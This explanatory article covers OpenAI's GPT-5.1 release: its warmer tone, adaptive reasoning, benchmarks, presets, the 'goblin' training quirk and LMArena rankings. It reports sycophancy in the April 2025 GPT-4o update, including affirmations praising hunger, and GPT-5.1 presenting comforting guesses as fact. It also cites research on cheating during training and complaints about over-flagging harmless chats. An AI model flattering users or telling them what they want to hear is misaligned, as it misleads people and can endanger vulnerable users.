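# GPT-5.1: OpenAI's warmer, customizable update to GPT-5 (November 2025)

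## What was GPT-5.1, and why did OpenAI make it?

GPT-5.1 was a pair of large language models that OpenAI released in its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 12 November 2025 as an upgrade to that August's GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1 Instant was the fast model that handled most everyday questions. GPT-5.1 Thinking was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), that it had heard from users that an AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. The new models therefore had a warmer default tone, followed instructions more closely and varied how long they reasoned, and ChatGPT gained more preset personalities.

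Two earlier episodes explain why OpenAI emphasized enjoyment. In April it had withdrawn an update to an older model, GPT-4o, because the update made the model flatter people. In August many users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.1 to be warmer without flattering people. Both problems come from how a chat model learns what counts as a good answer.

### Preference training and sycophancy

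A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

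The score is the reward signal, and OpenAI uses several at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Others measure whether users like the answer, based partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. If being liked counts for more in the total, training will produce a model that is better at being liked, even if its answers become less correct, helpful or safe.

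That can lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, even when it is false or against their interests. Users also call it "glazing". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject describes models that exploit quirks in human judges so that their responses look preferable without being better. Warmth is a separate quality, since a model can be kind while telling someone that their business plan will fail.

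### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and was the default model for most users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations toward productive outcomes. But OpenAI later said that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger for a user who feigned an eating disorder and asked for them.

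On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and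 that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory of past chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and presented no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the thumbs data is the main suspected cause but not a proven one.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behavior looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version before everyone else gets it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. It promised to block future launches over problems with personality or behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

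In the first account, OpenAI argued that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It promised that users would soon be able to choose from several, which foreshadowed GPT-5.1.

### The GPT-5 launch and the complaints about tone

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with four optional personalities. OpenAI meant the model to replace ChatGPT's confusing menu of models with a router that sends each query to a suitable model. The same day, the company removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT without a deprecation period, as the developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Conversations that had used one of the removed models opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

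The reaction was fierce, and much of it was about the new model's manner. Fortune (2025) reported that users found it colder and harsher than GPT-4o, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, some complained about its writing, and others grieved for GPT-4o as a friend and confidant. Willison highlighted a Reddit comment from someone who didn't need a professional coding model and relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance". In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, also in Fortune, Goldman (2025) called the result a product and trust crisis.

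Some of this backlash had causes other than GPT-5's personality. People had lost a tool they used every day without warning, and they would have had reason to complain whatever the replacement was like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also admitted that the router had been down for a chunk of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it was (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back. On 8 August Altman said that Plus subscribers would regain access, and by 12 August the model was in the menu for all paying users, with a promise of plenty of notice before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which Altman conceded that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

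On 15 August, OpenAI changed GPT-5 itself, making its default personality warmer after feedback that the first version was too reserved and professional. The model now offered small acknowledgments, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. The company said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But OpenAI now defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", which was much narrower than its account in May, when it had also included validating users' doubts and encouraging them to act on impulse. A model could pass a test for flattery and still agree with people when it should not. OpenAI did concede in the notes that making a model warm without making it sycophantic was an unsolved research problem.

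On the day of the August adjustment, Altman wrote that the real answer was "letting users customize ChatGPT's style much more", rather than the adjustment itself. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the post.

### Restrictions on mental-health grounds

Some users were asking for a friendlier ChatGPT while OpenAI was under pressure over the earlier friendly version's effects on others. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The parents of a teenager who took his own life were suing the company for wrongful death, and in October California's governor introduced new rules for chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) connects the lawsuit and the rules to the worry that human-sounding AI can aggravate mental-health problems.

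In this period, OpenAI mostly responded by making ChatGPT less intimate. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to recognize distress more accurately, calm a conversation down and point people to crisis services. The router had been sending such conversations to slower reasoning models, but now it would send them to GPT-5 Instant, because OpenAI judged that it did equally well and replied sooner. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that more than 170 mental-health experts helped with the work. The same day, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec against language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness as the cases the section covers.

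Between those two dates, on 14 October, Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". A new version would follow in a few weeks, with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o", as NDTV quotes him. ChatGPT would act like a friend if a user wanted that, and Altman denied that the purpose was to increase usage.

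That new version was GPT-5.1. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it wrote that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who preferred the old model's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor. The subset was probably never large. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, although that figure understates its appeal because only paying customers could choose it.

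### The release of 12 November 2025

OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant warmer, more intelligent and better at following instructions. In one of its examples, a user told the model to always reply in six words, then asked where to travel that summer. GPT-5 gave a six-word answer but added a paragraph of suggestions, while GPT-5.1 Instant gave only six words. It was also the first Instant model that could pause to reason before answering harder questions. GPT-5.1 Thinking matched its thinking time more closely to the difficulty of the task and used less jargon in its explanations.

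GPT-5.1 Thinking was also warmer, and OpenAI presented the following example as an improvement. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone took them for an idiot. GPT-5 replied that most people "probably didn't think that" and offered tips on stain removal. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered "no, they didn't" and added that such moments make a person more likable. The second reply is more comforting, but it states as fact what other people thought, which the model couldn't know.

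Most users did not need to choose between the two models, because the router, now called GPT-5.1 Auto, still picked one for each query. OpenAI spread the rollout over several days to keep the service stable, starting with paying users on the Pro, Plus, Go and Business plans, then moving to free and logged-out users. Enterprise and Edu customers had seven days to turn on GPT-5.1 early before it became the sole default for them too.

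In OpenAI's API, which lets developers call its models from other software, GPT-5.1 Instant was named gpt-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-5.1 Thinking was named gpt-5.1. On 19 November, OpenAI also replaced GPT-5 Pro, its model for the most difficult questions, with GPT-5.1 Pro. It released three Codex variants for programming as well, which endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* dates to 13 and 19 November.

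This time OpenAI let paying subscribers keep using the old models, GPT-5 Instant and Thinking, instead of removing them overnight. The models stayed in the legacy models menu for three months so that subscribers could compare the versions and adapt, and OpenAI said it would announce later retirements well in advance. It kept to the schedule and removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with GPT-4o.

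### Succession and retirement

GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's newest general model for 29 days. GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December 2025, and OpenAI said the new model kept the warmer, more conversational tone introduced in GPT-5.1 Instant. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 Instant, Thinking and Pro from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. It also removed the GPT-5.1 models from custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

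GPT-5.1 Instant left the API before the reasoning model did. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for Instant's API version, gpt-5.1-chat-latest, and for the GPT-5.1 Codex variants. On 18 November 2025, when OpenAI told developers it would withdraw the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest, then less than a week old, as the replacement, which is a small piece of evidence about what Instant was for. OpenAI announced the retirement of the reasoning model, gpt-5.1, on 1 October 2026 and set its shutdown for 1 April 2027, so developers could still call it in December 2026.

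## How did it decide when to think, and how were its personalities made?

A reasoning model thinks by writing working text before its answer, in fragments of words called tokens. More tokens can make the answer more accurate, but the user waits longer, and developers, who pay by the token, pay more. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI tried to use fewer tokens on easy questions and more on hard ones.

### Choosing a model and choosing to think

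In ChatGPT, the router sent requests to either Instant or Thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card*, when the router first appeared, its choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

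Once selected, Instant decided whether to think before answering, and Thinking decided how long to think. OpenAI called both abilities adaptive reasoning, and users still got them when they picked a model themselves instead of using the router. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison had wondered whether adaptive reasoning meant the end of the router. When he learned that ChatGPT would have both, he found the arrangement "more confusing" than GPT-5's.

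A hard question that looked easy could get too little thought, because the router could send it to Instant and Instant could answer straight away. A user who suspected this could select Thinking by hand. When GPT-5.2 arrived in December, OpenAI stopped routing questions automatically for people on the free and Go plans. They got Instant unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI presented the change as giving them more choice.

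### How long Thinking took

OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking on a representative mix of ChatGPT tasks, with both models set to Standard thinking time. The new model was roughly twice as fast on the fastest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest.

The average wait could still have risen. Suppose, with invented times, that a user asks eight easy questions and two hard ones. GPT-5 Thinking takes 10 seconds on each easy question and 60 on each hard one, an average of 20 seconds. GPT-5.1 Thinking takes 5 seconds on each easy question and 120 on each hard one, an average of 28. With this halving and doubling, the average falls only if the easy questions originally took up more than two-thirds of the total time. The real pattern was probably less extreme, since OpenAI's figures describe the two ends of the range and not the tasks in between.

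In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that people preferred faster responses.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 on an easy prompt, which asks for a command that lists the packages installed through npm, a tool for managing JavaScript software. GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and took 10 seconds, while GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens and took 2 seconds. GPT-5.1 also gave two versions of the command instead of one. OpenAI wrote that it had "overhauled" how it trained the model to think but did not explain the new method.

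### Effort levels in the API

Developers using the API chose a model themselves, without a router, and set its reasoning effort. This setting controlled how much the model thought in general, while adaptive reasoning varied the amount from task to task. GPT-5 had four levels: minimal, low, medium and high. GPT-5.1 added a new default, "none", at which the model answered without reasoning. OpenAI recommended low or medium effort for more complex tasks, and high effort when reliability mattered more than speed.

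The new "none" level suited software that has to respond quickly, such as a customer-service agent. OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 at "none" was better than GPT-5 at "minimal" at coding, following instructions, using search and calling several tools at once. Sierra, one of its customers, reported a 20% improvement in fast tool calling. In its prompting guide, OpenAI also suggested "none" to developers who were still using GPT-4.1 for tasks that needed no reasoning.

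One drawback of the default was that developers who switched from GPT-5 without setting the effort level got a model that did not reason at all. Willison (2025), in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*, tried the default and high settings on his usual test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The default drew wheels without spokes, and high effort drew four spokes per wheel. He thought both looked like a step back from GPT-5, although one drawing per setting is only anecdotal evidence.

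### Benchmark scores

OpenAI published scores for both models at high effort, in percent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics, with Python | 26.7 | 26.3 |
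| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Tau2-bench Airline | Customer service with tools | 67.0 | 62.6 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2-bench Retail | Customer service with tools | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| BrowseComp Long Context 128k | Finding answers in long web material | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Coding improved most clearly, with GPT-5.1 solving about 17 more of the 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified. Science scores rose a little, and mathematics scores hardly changed. Customer-service results were mixed. GPT-5.1 gained 4.4 points on airline tasks but lost 3.2 on retail tasks. It also lost a point on telecom tasks, even though OpenAI had given it a short, generically helpful prompt for those tasks to improve its performance.

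The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* concluded from these numbers that GPT-5.1 was a fine-tuning update, meaning further training of an existing model. The scores fit that conclusion but cannot prove how OpenAI made the model. They also provide little evidence about Instant, for which OpenAI claimed significant improvements on AIME 2025 and on Codeforces, a test of competitive programming. Larger gains are plausible for Instant because it could now think before answering hard problems.

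### Presets and the instructions behind them

ChatGPT users could change the models' personality by choosing from eight presets. Four had existed under other names since GPT-5 launched, and three were new.

| Preset | Earlier name | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Balanced |
| Friendly | Listener | Warm and chatty |
| Efficient | Robot | Concise and plain |
| Nerdy | Nerd | Exploratory and enthusiastic |
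| Cynical | Cynic | Sarcastic and dry |
| Professional | New | Polished and precise |
| Candid | New | Direct and encouraging |
| Quirky | New | Playful and imaginative |

A preset is text that OpenAI adds to the system prompt, so the same model can serve every preset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the text for Nerdy, which describes the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and contains instructions to undercut pretension with playful language.

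Those instructions work only if the model follows them, and OpenAI also trained it to do so. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave the model the Nerdy prompt and used a reward signal designed to favor responses in the Nerdy style. Training for a preset changed the model that everyone used, though choosing a preset did not retrain it.

OpenAI's help page on personalities says a preset does not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules apply. The preset also does not affect everything ChatGPT writes. If a user who has chosen Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code should look like ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions in the chat can weaken or override the preset.

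Still, a change of style can shift the message. The help page shows how each preset might respond to someone whose text was read an hour ago but not answered, and who wonders if they are overthinking it. Default starts by comforting the user, saying that it is "totally normal" to spiral a bit. Efficient corrects the user's inference, saying that they are "assuming intent from silence" and cannot conclude anything without more data.

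### Custom instructions and finer controls

Users who wanted something other than the presets could write custom instructions, which apply to every chat. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, admitted that these had not always worked. She cited people who told ChatGPT to avoid em dashes and got them anyway, and personalities that drifted during a conversation. She promised that GPT-5.1 would stick to instructions over multiple turns.

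The six-word example from the launch shows the kind of lapse she meant. GPT-5 broke the rule in one of its three replies, and GPT-5.1 Instant broke it in none. But a word limit is easy to check, and one chosen example does not establish how often either model failed to follow instructions.

OpenAI also began an experiment that let a small number of users adjust how concise, warm or easy to scan responses were and how often emojis appeared. ChatGPT could offer to change these settings when someone asked for a particular tone. On 19 December 2025, OpenAI launched revised controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. The controls outlasted GPT-5.1 and were still in ChatGPT in late 2026.

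OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* treats warmth as a matter of tone. A less warm response should be just as long and complete but sound more neutral. For a user preparing for a job interview, the warmer sample begins "You've got this", while the cooler one starts directly with researching the company and practicing answers.

OpenAI adjusted the default personality in a similar way in January 2026, when it changed the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

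### What "warmer" meant in practice

OpenAI illustrated GPT-5.1 Instant's new default with the example of a user who feels stressed and asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5's reply begins with "a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress" and sorts them by how much time they take. GPT-5.1 Instant's reply begins with "I've got you, Ron", adds that stress is normal, "especially with everything you've got going on lately", and sorts its tips by how the user might be feeling.

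Both models give almost the same advice, suggesting breathing exercises, naming things one can see and touch, calm music, a walk, stretching and a warm shower. GPT-5.1 sounds warmer mostly because of its opening, its use of the person's name and details such as recommending Brian Eno. The warmth also depends on apparent familiarity with the user, whose message gives neither a name nor any account of recent events. Simo wrote that memory is closely linked to how people experience ChatGPT's personality, and that ChatGPT feels attentive when it recalls something relevant but awkward when the memory is misplaced.

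### The goblin inquiry

Some users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar, and their complaints led OpenAI to check the model for verbal tics soon after the launch. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models used the words in metaphors, such as calling something a "little goblin". OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

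The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The Nerdy preset produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the other styles combined. If an internet fad had been the cause, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across the styles.

The Nerdy prompt's request for playful language explained part of the pattern. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without creature words that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal for the Nerdy style stood out for giving higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage measures how consistent the preference was, not how large.

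The remaining puzzle was why people who had never selected Nerdy also got goblins. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a creature word.
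3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word, including in other styles.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see if the goblins disappeared, so its account rests on a strong pattern and a plausible mechanism. Some of the best evidence is that GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, so the preset's prompt could not have been the cause.

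OpenAI retired Nerdy on 17 March 2026, six days after GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, and moved its users to the default personality. In that day's release notes, OpenAI gave simpler options and better responses as its reasons and did not mention goblins. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. As a stopgap, OpenAI told that model in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

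### Keeping a trained style in its place

The inquiry suggests that OpenAI could not confine the effects of training to one preset. The model kept what it had learned from the Nerdy training even when users switched Nerdy off. How far such habits spread may depend on the setting in which a model learns them.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this with goblins and three other behaviors, including sycophancy. They trained two small open models to show each behavior under one system prompt, then measured how often it appeared under others. The goblin behavior spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when trained under some others. To explain the difference, the researchers compared the models' internal activity under each prompt with their activity under no special prompt. The closer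 the two were, the further the behavior tended to spread (the correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

They then changed that distance on purpose by training a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would by default, and afterwards taught it sycophancy. Without the first training step, sycophancy was 26 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, but with it the gap was only 5.6 points. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so that habit remained fairly confined to the training prompt.

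If the same holds for ChatGPT, a playful default makes it harder to keep a playful preset's habits separate. OpenAI had said GPT-5.1 Instant often surprised early testers with its playfulness. But Zhao and colleagues ran these tests using supervised fine-tuning on models far smaller than OpenAI's, and did not reproduce the loop in which a model's outputs become its next training data. They also found a possible remedy, which is to penalize a model during training for drifting from a reference persona. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, the penalty cut cheating on tasks from at least 42% to at most 0.2% while keeping the gains in accuracy.

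Behavior learned in one subject also spreads to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, then measured the same behavior in other fields. How often a model showed the behavior in the training field predicted how often it did so elsewhere. Models that learned sycophancy from legal questions were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sports as on legal questions. Training only a model's last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to the spread of sycophancy.

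## What did users and LMArena voters make of it?

Reviewers mostly judged GPT-5.1 a modest but useful improvement on GPT-5. Many found it better at following instructions, but they disagreed about its personality, which some thought human and others gushing. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, its reasoning model ranked above both GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.2.

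The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the early reactions in a post, *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. He gathered comments from social media and included every reply to his own request for opinions. The commenters follow AI closely and chose to respond, so the post shows the kinds of reaction but not how common each was. Mowshowitz warned that people asked about a small update often rate the whole model, or language models in general, instead of the changes.

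### A modest upgrade

Mowshowitz himself considered GPT-5.1 an incremental upgrade, mainly in how it handled custom instructions. Apart from the coding score, he said the gains and losses in OpenAI's benchmark results roughly cancelled out. He disliked the new personality and expected to keep Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as his main model.

Press reviewers reached similar conclusions. Eric Hal Schwartz compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 for TechRadar, found that the new model followed prompts more consistently, and called it an "incremental improvement". Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide praised its mathematics and coding but preferred the results from Google's Gemini 3, which came out six days after GPT-5.1.

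Some users were far more enthusiastic. One said that within an hour GPT-5.1 had proposed ten improvements to his app that no other model had suggested. Others had trouble using GPT-5.1 for work that GPT-5 could do. A user who generated stock research reports found that it got stuck on trivial calculations, ran out of tool calls and produced nothing.

OpenAI published endorsements, all from companies that build coding tools. Warp made GPT-5.1 the default for new users, and Cline reported a 7% improvement on its code-editing test. OpenAI chose which endorsements to print, so they are weak evidence. Mowshowitz thought one read so much like a chatbot's writing that he wondered how real the rest were.

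### Better writing and better obedience

The policy analyst Dean Ball called GPT-5.1 Thinking "very, very good" and said its writing was lovely. He thought earlier reasoning models had given too much detail and too little context, and that OpenAI had fixed this without making the model less intelligent. Most people who replied to him agreed. Another user, who had found GPT-5 Thinking too dry to talk to, thought GPT-5.1 Thinking was livelier but much wordier.

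Users who praised the writing usually qualified their praise. One gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same complex writing task, and judged GPT-5.1 the most intelligent but far behind on style. Another thought it very good for technical writing but too formulaic for stories. A third suspected that OpenAI had replaced one set of clichés with another that was harder to notice.

Users disagreed less about how well GPT-5.1 followed instructions. One user had long told ChatGPT not to act as an echo chamber, and said that GPT-5.1 was the first version to obey and push back. Altman announced that the model would finally avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. The writer Gwern Branwen asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problem or only removed the most useful sign that a machine had written something, and another user noticed that the model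 used more colons.

### Wordy, simplified or overfamiliar

Users disagreed about the length of its answers. One said the model "yaps way too much" unless told to be concise, while another found he could delete his standing request for concise answers. Mowshowitz guessed that custom instructions and memory were overriding the defaults, which would mean these users were in effect testing different products.

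OpenAI had advertised the simplification that users complained about, saying that GPT-5.1 Thinking used less jargon. In its example, which asked for an explanation of two baseball statistics, BABIP and wRC+, the newer model spelled out abbreviations such as HR for home runs. Mowshowitz preferred GPT-5's shorter answer, reasoning that anyone who asks about those statistics already knows the abbreviations. One disappointed user said that OpenAI had replaced a fellow academic with "the dumb friend", who talked in snippets like advertising copy.

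Others found the warmth grating. One user reported that GPT-5.1 wrote a full paragraph praising a question that GPT-5 would simply have answered. Another chose Efficient, the plainest preset, and still got a reply that began by praising his question. Mowshowitz found the opening of OpenAI's stress-relief example condescending.

Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the reply about spilled coffee. He didn't mind it telling the user that people barely notice such things, which the other chatbots he tried also did. But GPT-5.1 Thinking also praised the user for staying in the meeting, though the user hadn't said whether they stayed, and said the mishap made them more likable. He called these additions spin. Since OpenAI had presumably picked its best examples, he took this one as a bad sign of what the company considered good.

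Some people also defended the model's warmth. One user worked out a business idea with GPT-5.1 while discussing a family problem. He was impressed when the model then made a good case that he would be miserable running that kind of business. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a model attentive to feelings may be better at noticing this kind of problem.

### The GPT-4o loyalists

OpenAI wanted GPT-5.1 to recover some of what people liked about GPT-4o. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for getting around models' safety rules, thought it had succeeded and saw the essence of GPT-4o all over the new model. Users campaigning under #Keep4o disagreed. One complained of its censorship, therapy-speak and general risk aversion. Another argued that no preset could replace GPT-4o, because its manner had adapted to each person over time. That user hadn't liked GPT-5 either, but objected to losing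 it too, arguing that AI models deserve more respect than to be retired so quickly.

The objection about presets has some merit, because a preset is the same for everyone who picks it, and this user missed a manner that had adapted to one person. The campaigners also complained that OpenAI was ignoring them. Mowshowitz replied that the company had listened and disagreed, and that people should not mistake the loudest users for the majority.

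### The Reddit session

OpenAI staff also took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. By Mowshowitz's count, they wrote 59 replies to 1,100 comments. They passed over the most popular comments, which tended to be hostile. Reddit's filters hid OpenAI's answers as suspicious until someone approved them, and users then downvoted many of them, so they were hard to find.

Most of the criticism was about safety rules and OpenAI's handling of its models rather than GPT-5.1 itself. Users complained that ChatGPT treated harmless conversations as dangerous. OpenAI staff conceded that this happened too often. They said their detection was imprecise and that they would rather flag a harmless conversation than miss a dangerous one. They said they would keep the system that moved sensitive chats to another model, and expected it to improve once ChatGPT could tell adults from minors.

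They had no firm plan for the adult mode that Altman had promised a month earlier. They also said OpenAI could not keep GPT-4o in its old form because the psychological risk was too high. Mowshowitz agreed on that point but thought they had made a weak case that GPT-5.1 was smarter, since they offered little beyond its coding score.

### How LMArena turns votes into scores

Comments like these come from people who know which model they are using and often have a grievance. On LMArena, by contrast, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site as Chatbot Arena, and by September 2025 it had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors.

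LMArena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each model a score so that the differences between scores fit the observed results as closely as possible. If A and B are the scores of two models, the chance that the first wins a vote is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

When two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and each has a 50% chance of winning. The chance depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 points to every model wouldn't change it.

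CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 1486 and GPT-5.1 Thinking at high effort a score of 1455 on the same day in about March 2026. With a 31-point gap, Gemini would win about 54% of the votes that picked a winner between the two, or 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)), and GPT-5.1 would win about 46%. Many models can fit into a gap that small, so a model can drop several places while voters like it almost as much as before.

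The scores are also uncertain. In the same table, the margin of error was 9 points either way for a model with about 5,000 votes and 3 points for one with 103,000.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMArena's main text ranking therefore uses style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores. The site, now called Arena, also publishes a ranking without the adjustment. Style control doesn't adjust for other parts of style, so an answer can still win votes by being friendly.

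### Where GPT-5.1 ranked

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that GPT-5.1 entered the text ranking on 19 November 2025, one day after Gemini 3 Pro and two days after Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's xAI.

*Emerging AI Tools for Literature Review*, a library guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reproduces LMArena's top ten from 19 November. Gemini 3 Pro was first, followed by the two versions of Grok 4.1. The only OpenAI models were GPT-4.5, in eighth place, and GPT-4o, in tenth. No version of GPT-5 appeared, but LMArena added GPT-5.1 that day, possibly after the librarians had copied the list.

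An archived copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* has the ranking from around the start of January 2026, after GPT-5.2 had joined. These are the leader and the main OpenAI entries:

| Rank | Entry | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-3-pro | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| 8 | gpt-5.1-high | GPT-5.1 Thinking, high effort |
| 15 | gpt-4.5-preview | GPT-4.5 |
| 16 | gpt-5.2-high | GPT-5.2 Thinking, high effort |
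| 18 | chatgpt-4o-latest | GPT-4o as of March 2025 |
| 19 | gpt-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without reasoning |
| 20 | gpt-5.1 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, without reasoning |
| 21 | gpt-5-high | GPT-5 Thinking, high effort |
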